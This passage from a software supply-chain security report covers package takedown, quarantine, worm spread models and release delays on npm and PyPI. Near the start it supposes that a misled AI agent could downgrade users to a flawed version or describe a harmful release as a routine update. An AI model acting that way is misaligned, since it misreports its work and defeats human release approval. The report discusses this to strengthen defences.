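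Trusted publishing and attestations offer much less protection. They check which repository and process a release came from, but an authorized agent can legitimately change the source code and start that process. Such an agent would have the same power as keyv's attacker without having to break into an account. The attestation would be accurate but would not show whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

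Human approval works as long as the agent can't complete the second factor itself. An owner who gives the agent access to a passkey, or to a browser that can use one, removes the protection without the hub detecting it. A physical security key that someone has to touch is safer. The tokens npm introduced in September suit agents well because they let an agent submit a version but not publish it. Yet GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that the tokens keep other rights, including changing which version npm offers as the latest. A misled agent could use that right to send users back to an old version with a known flaw, without publishing anything.

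The person approving a release also needs information that the agent didn't write. A misled agent might describe a harmful change as a routine update, so a comparison with the previous version or a separate scan would be more reliable than the agent's summary. Agents can produce releases faster than a person can read them, and maintainers with a long queue might switch to a weaker setting, like the OpenClaw user who tired of approving commands.

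## Takedown, quarantine and release delays

Some malicious releases will get past any scanner or publishing rule. The harm they do depends on how quickly the hub reacts and how many people install them before it does. In this section, "host" means a package unless noted otherwise.

### What a hub can do after detection

The most direct response is to delete the malicious version. If the older versions are clean, as keyv's were, the hub can leave them in place. If the whole package was malicious, npm replaces it with an empty placeholder so that nobody else can register the name. The placeholder also protects people who use AI coding tools, because language models sometimes suggest the names of removed packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 13 of these placeholders among the npm names that current models suggested.

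Deleting a whole project from PyPI is practically irreversible, so an administrator has to be sure. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a milder option, available since August 2024. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read, and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. Quarantine is stricter than yanking, which marks a faulty release but still lets people install it.

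By the end of 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. With so few false alarms, they could probably act on weaker evidence. The main drawback is that quarantine, as first built, covers the whole project. If one release of a popular package is bad, users lose access to the good ones too.

PyPI had one full-time security employee in 2024, so it also planned automatic quarantine. Under one proposal, a project would be quarantined once two people had reported it, at least one of them a trusted researcher. Automatic quarantine was working by March 2026.

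A hub can also act against accounts. After one spam campaign, PyPI disabled more than 250 accounts and removed over 1,500 projects. Freezing an account stops new releases but leaves the old ones online, so the hub has to remove those separately. In March 2024, during a flood of malicious uploads, PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new packages from anyone, according to *CHASE* (2026).

Cancelling stolen tokens in bulk can stop many future releases at once. Ose and Steindler describe a GitHub service that lets people cancel leaked GitHub tokens found anywhere. Researchers could use it on the tokens that ChainDrop posted publicly. But a worm like Tensorlake's could respond by deleting the token owner's files.

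Warning the people who installed a bad release is harder, because anyone can download a public package anonymously. Hubs mostly publish advisories and rely on users to check them. `npm audit` compares a project's dependencies with GitHub's list of advisories, but it can't find a malicious release that nobody has reported. In *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works*, Aleinikov (2026) therefore warns against treating a clean result as proof of safety.

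### How long removal takes

The best-known figure for how long malicious packages stay available is an average of 209 days, from a 2020 study by Ohm and colleagues. Recent cases differ greatly from that average.

| Case | Time available | Who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Packages in the 2020 study | 209 days on average | Various |
| Stealer of Amazon cloud keys on PyPI, 2021 to 2024 | More than 3.5 years | Not stated |
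| Nx on npm, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Someone who alerted npm |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI users |
| telnyx on PyPI, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Trusted outside reporters |
| Fake Qwen model on Hugging Face, 2026 | 3 to 5 days | Ali and Case |
| keyv on npm, August 2026 | About 100 minutes | Someone who posted a warning on GitHub |
| Tensorlake on npm, October 2026 | A few hours | Socket, after 11 minutes |

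*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites the 209-day average, and *CHASE* reports the stealer with 37,100 downloads. *Dependency cooldowns* gives the Nx times, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the LiteLLM and telnyx times.

The table makes the improvement look larger than it is. A few packages that stay up for years can greatly raise an average, and most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that few people look at. The recent package cases are mostly hijacks of popular software, which people notice quickly. Such hijacks were already short-lived years ago. The poisoned releases of ua-parser-js, a JavaScript library, lasted about four hours in 2021, according to daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*.

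PyPI (2024) reported, however, that the time malware stayed online had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes. In 2025 it received over 2,000 malware reports and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. At least 160 reports took longer than a day, and these times don't include how long the malware was online before someone reported it.

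Outsiders found every case in the table for which the finder is known. This partly reflects which cases become public, because an upload that npm's scanner blocks before release never becomes an incident. But how quickly a hub responds also depends on how easily outsiders can reach it. For LiteLLM, about half of the 2.5 hours passed before the first report. PyPI received 13 reports through a button on the project's page, which it says sped up its response. In the telnyx case, reports triggered the quarantine automatically, but only almost two hours after the first report.

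### The race between growth and removal

ChainDrop's total started at 11 packages and doubled about every 45 minutes on average. The next table shows how far a worm with the same start and pace would spread before the hub stopped it completely. In the second column, the number of packages is unlimited. In the other two, the worm can reach only 5,000 or 1,000 packages with the tokens it finds, and growth slows as those packages run out, as in the SIS model.

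| Hub acts after | Infected, no limit | Infected, 5,000 within reach | Infected, 1,000 within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 28 | 28 | 27 |
| 4 hours | 443 | 408 | 310 |
| 12 hours | 721,000 | 4,970 | 999 |

The limit on how many packages the worm can reach makes almost no difference after one hour but starts to matter at around four hours. The worm would infect half of the packages after 4.9 hours if it could reach 1,000, or after 6.6 hours if it could reach 5,000. By twelve hours it has infected nearly every package it can reach, so acting then shortens the time that packages stay poisoned but no longer reduces their number.

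Nobody knows how many packages a single outbreak could reach. The largest published counts are about 800 to 1,300, but hubs were removing releases during those outbreaks, which might otherwise have spread to more packages.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 41 hijacked releases from 2018 to 2026 and found that half stayed online for 3.1 hours or less. In that time, the unlimited worm would have infected about 190 packages. Acting an hour earlier would reduce that to about 77. A slightly faster response therefore helps a lot on the first morning but very little by the second.

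The calculation optimistically assumes that one action stops the worm. ChainDrop kept spreading after npm began removing copies. A hub that only deletes copies as it finds them has to do so faster than new ones appear. With a doubling time of 45 minutes, each copy would have to be deleted within about 65 minutes on average, and keyv's copy lasted about 100. Cancelling a token is usually more efficient than deleting packages one at a time, because a single token may give access to a hundred of them.

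### Release delays

Users can also use a release delay, called a cooldown in many tools, so that they install a new version only after it has been public for a set time. If the hub removes the version during that time, these users never install it.

Installers adopted release delays quickly. The blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026) counts five JavaScript package managers, including npm, that added them between September 2025 and February 2026. Python's main installers now offer them too. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, waits one day by default but accepts a newer version if no older one fits. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026. It proposes security fixes immediately, because delaying them would leave known flaws open.

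Few projects used Dependabot's delay before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had tried the delay, most often set to seven days. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organizations used some libraries on the day they were released.

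In the LiteLLM attack, people downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times before the quarantine. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's normal download rate that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. Waiting even a few hours before installing new releases would have protected them.

A delay also slows a worm. If everyone had waited a day during the ChainDrop outbreak, each step from one publisher to the next would have taken at least a day, and by then npm would probably have removed the release. With a reproduction number of 2.7, a rough estimate for ChainDrop, the outbreak would shrink even if only 63% of the machines that hold useful tokens waited. Once the worm is on such a machine, though, delays on other machines do not stop it from publishing to every package the token covers.

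#### How many attacks a delay would have avoided

The best measurement so far is Santos-Grueiro's, which covers 41 releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the releases, and a seven-day delay 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown, so a seven-day delay might have kept it out too. None of the other 40 stayed online for more than 2.5 days, so a three-day delay would also have kept them all out.

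Other counts support the same conclusion but are less rigorous. William Woodruff, who helped to popularize delays, looked at ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. In the survey on daniakash.pages.dev, a seven-day delay would have blocked 11 of 21 well-known incidents, or 11 of 16 after excluding five that were ordinary flaws or attacks outside package hubs. Datadog Security Labs calculates that a 12-hour delay would have blocked both the Nx and axios attacks.

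Tassio (2026) recommends a release delay of eight days, based on detection times for npm malware in GitHub's advisory database, which is a broader source than a list of famous attacks.

All of these figures leave out malware that nobody has found. The PyPI stealer lasted more than three years, longer than any practical release delay. Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to adapt by making their code wait before it does anything. That would get past a defense that relies on victims noticing harm, but a scanner that reads the code could still find the malware during the delay.

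#### What happens if everyone waits

A release delay works only if someone finds the malware before the delay ends. The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If all users waited a week, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm, and the attack might begin a week later.

In a forum thread of the same title, started by carlana, Woodruff replied that people who wait to install new releases rely mainly on security companies, which scan those releases because they earn money by finding malware first. He said scanning had caught the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, and that although there were victims, the malware's discovery did not depend on them.

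His argument is strong in general but less certain for LiteLLM, because PyPI attributes the 13 reports to "concerned users" without explaining how they noticed the problem. Tensorlake is a better example, because Socket flagged it within 11 minutes. Researchers have also found quiet malware without relying on victims' complaints. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a scanner that found 219 malicious packages on PyPI, all of which administrators confirmed and removed. But people had downloaded those packages 39,420 times in three months, so the scanners then in use had missed them.

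A commenter in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* points out that if everyone waited to install new releases, only scanners would examine them during the delay. That would still help against any attack the scanners can catch. If they caught 90% of malicious releases, the other 10% would still reach users, possibly all at the same time. Staggered installation would reduce that risk. Installation is already staggered to some extent because pnpm waits one day, Dependabot three and many projects seven.

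The free-rider essay proposes that hubs apply the delay themselves. Each new release would wait in a queue where scanners and volunteers could inspect it. The hub would also notify the package's maintainers, who could stop a release they had not made. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would also protect people who have never heard of release delays, and those who install something by hand outside a project that has a delay set. The author wants the same for instructions written for AI agents, because he doubts that telling an agent to be careful with new ones is enough.

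Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks hubs would resist it. Someone would have to decide, at any hour, which urgent security fixes may skip the queue. npm's scan before release is in effect a queue of a few minutes. gem.coop, a small community server for Ruby packages, offers a version of its index that delays new releases by 48 hours. A general delay on npm or PyPI would be a much larger change, because their users expect releases to be available within seconds.

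### Why fixing one's own dependencies protects little

Some developers avoid surprise updates by pinning, which means requiring one exact version of a dependency instead of a range. He et al. tested how much this helps by reconstructing the dependency trees of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub at five points between September 2022 and September 2023. They then rebuilt the trees as if each project had pinned all its direct dependencies.

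The main measure was the number of links in a project's dependency tree that would accept a new release automatically, since a malicious update could enter through any of them. Pinning barely lowered the average, from 432 to 428. It helped small projects somewhat, but in the statistical model it increased the number for trees with more than 498 dependencies. About a quarter of the GitHub projects had trees that large.

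One reason is that developers can pin only their direct dependencies. The median GitHub project had 11 of these and 150 indirect ones. The maintainers of the 11 packages choose which versions of their own dependencies to accept, and most accept a range. The other reason is specific to npm. If two packages need the same library and accept overlapping ranges, npm can install one copy for both. If one requires an exact version that the other doesn't accept, npm installs two copies, each of which may bring in further dependencies that accept updates.

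Pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known security flaws from 2.1 to 2.7, because fixes no longer arrived automatically. This assumes that developers never updated the pinned versions themselves, so careful teams would do better.

For individual applications, He and colleagues recommend a lock file, which also covers indirect dependencies. Only 44% of the GitHub projects had saved one with their code. But a package can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it. A release delay avoids part of this problem, because installers such as pnpm apply it to indirect dependencies too.

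#### Pinning by a few central packages

In a second test, He and colleagues simulated attacks on a network of 1,566,434 npm packages. They assumed an attacker would pick one of the 1,000 packages with the most influence on downloads. Without defenses, the average attack affected 1.93% of all npm downloads.

They then let the maintainers of a few well-placed packages pin their dependencies and check every update before accepting it. The table shows how much this reduced the average damage.

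| Packages that pin and check | Only direct dependencies pinned | Whole trees pinned and passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

If the maintainers of 100 packages pinned only their direct dependencies, the share of downloads affected would drop to about 1.3%, or to 0.5% if they pinned whole dependency trees. Pinning whole trees would require npm to let packages pass on their lock files. These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes that the maintainers review every update immediately and never miss a malicious one. Still, paying for careful review at 100 packages is far more realistic than asking millions of developers to review updates themselves.

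### Shared lists and GitHub's company filter

When one organization identifies a malicious package, others can block it if they learn of it in time. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, keeps a public list of malicious packages. According to Aleinikov, GitHub added this list to its own advisory database in August 2026, so `npm audit` and similar tools can draw on both.

Such lists also help mirror operators. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major PyPI mirrors. An operator who regularly checked a mirror against the shared list could automatically delete any listed packages.

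GitHub's package firewall, introduced on October 20, combines such a list with a delay. By default it holds new npm versions for one day, but administrators can extend this to up to 365 days or turn it off. It also stops a version that suddenly adds an install script, according to Antipov (2026), in *Хотели установить библиотеку — получили червя. GitHub закрывает npm-реестр корпоративным фильтром*.

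Those settings would have helped against most of the 2026 npm worms, since a one-day delay works even before anyone has recognized the worm. But the firewall is available only to GitHub's enterprise customers, covers only npm and works only on machines that the customer has set to use it. Many of the volunteers whose tokens worms steal will not have it, though they can get much of the same protection for free by setting a delay in their own installer.

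### Worms that cross hubs

A hub can delete only the copies it stores itself. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious modules for the programming language Go. Developers usually download Go modules through a proxy that keeps its own copies. At least 1,577 malicious modules had reached the proxy before their source disappeared from GitHub, and many remained available from the proxy long afterwards.

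Stolen credentials cause a similar problem across hubs. In March 2026, TeamPCP ran a five-day campaign that began by compromising tools on GitHub, including 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's build component, according to StepSecurity. Credentials stolen there let the attackers publish malicious releases of LiteLLM and telnyx on PyPI. PyPI removed those releases and helped both projects replace their tokens, but it could not repair Trivy and had no list of the other projects whose PyPI tokens had leaked through Trivy.

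An invented example shows why hubs need to act together. Suppose each infected package on npm or PyPI causes 0.9 new infections on its own hub and 0.4 on the other. The worm would die out on either hub alone, but its combined reproduction number is 1.3. Halving the removal time on npm alone would lower that number only to 1.04, so the outbreak would continue. Cutting removal times by a third on both hubs would lower it to 0.87 and end the outbreak.

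To cancel stolen tokens before a worm uses them on another hub, hubs would have to tell one another about the worm within minutes and share which publishers it had reached. Advisories are too slow, and they list packages rather than stolen tokens. A person's npm and PyPI accounts may also have different names and email addresses, so npm often can't tell PyPI whose tokens to cancel. The victim knows which accounts were on the infected machine, so warning them directly may be the quickest way to protect the other hubs.
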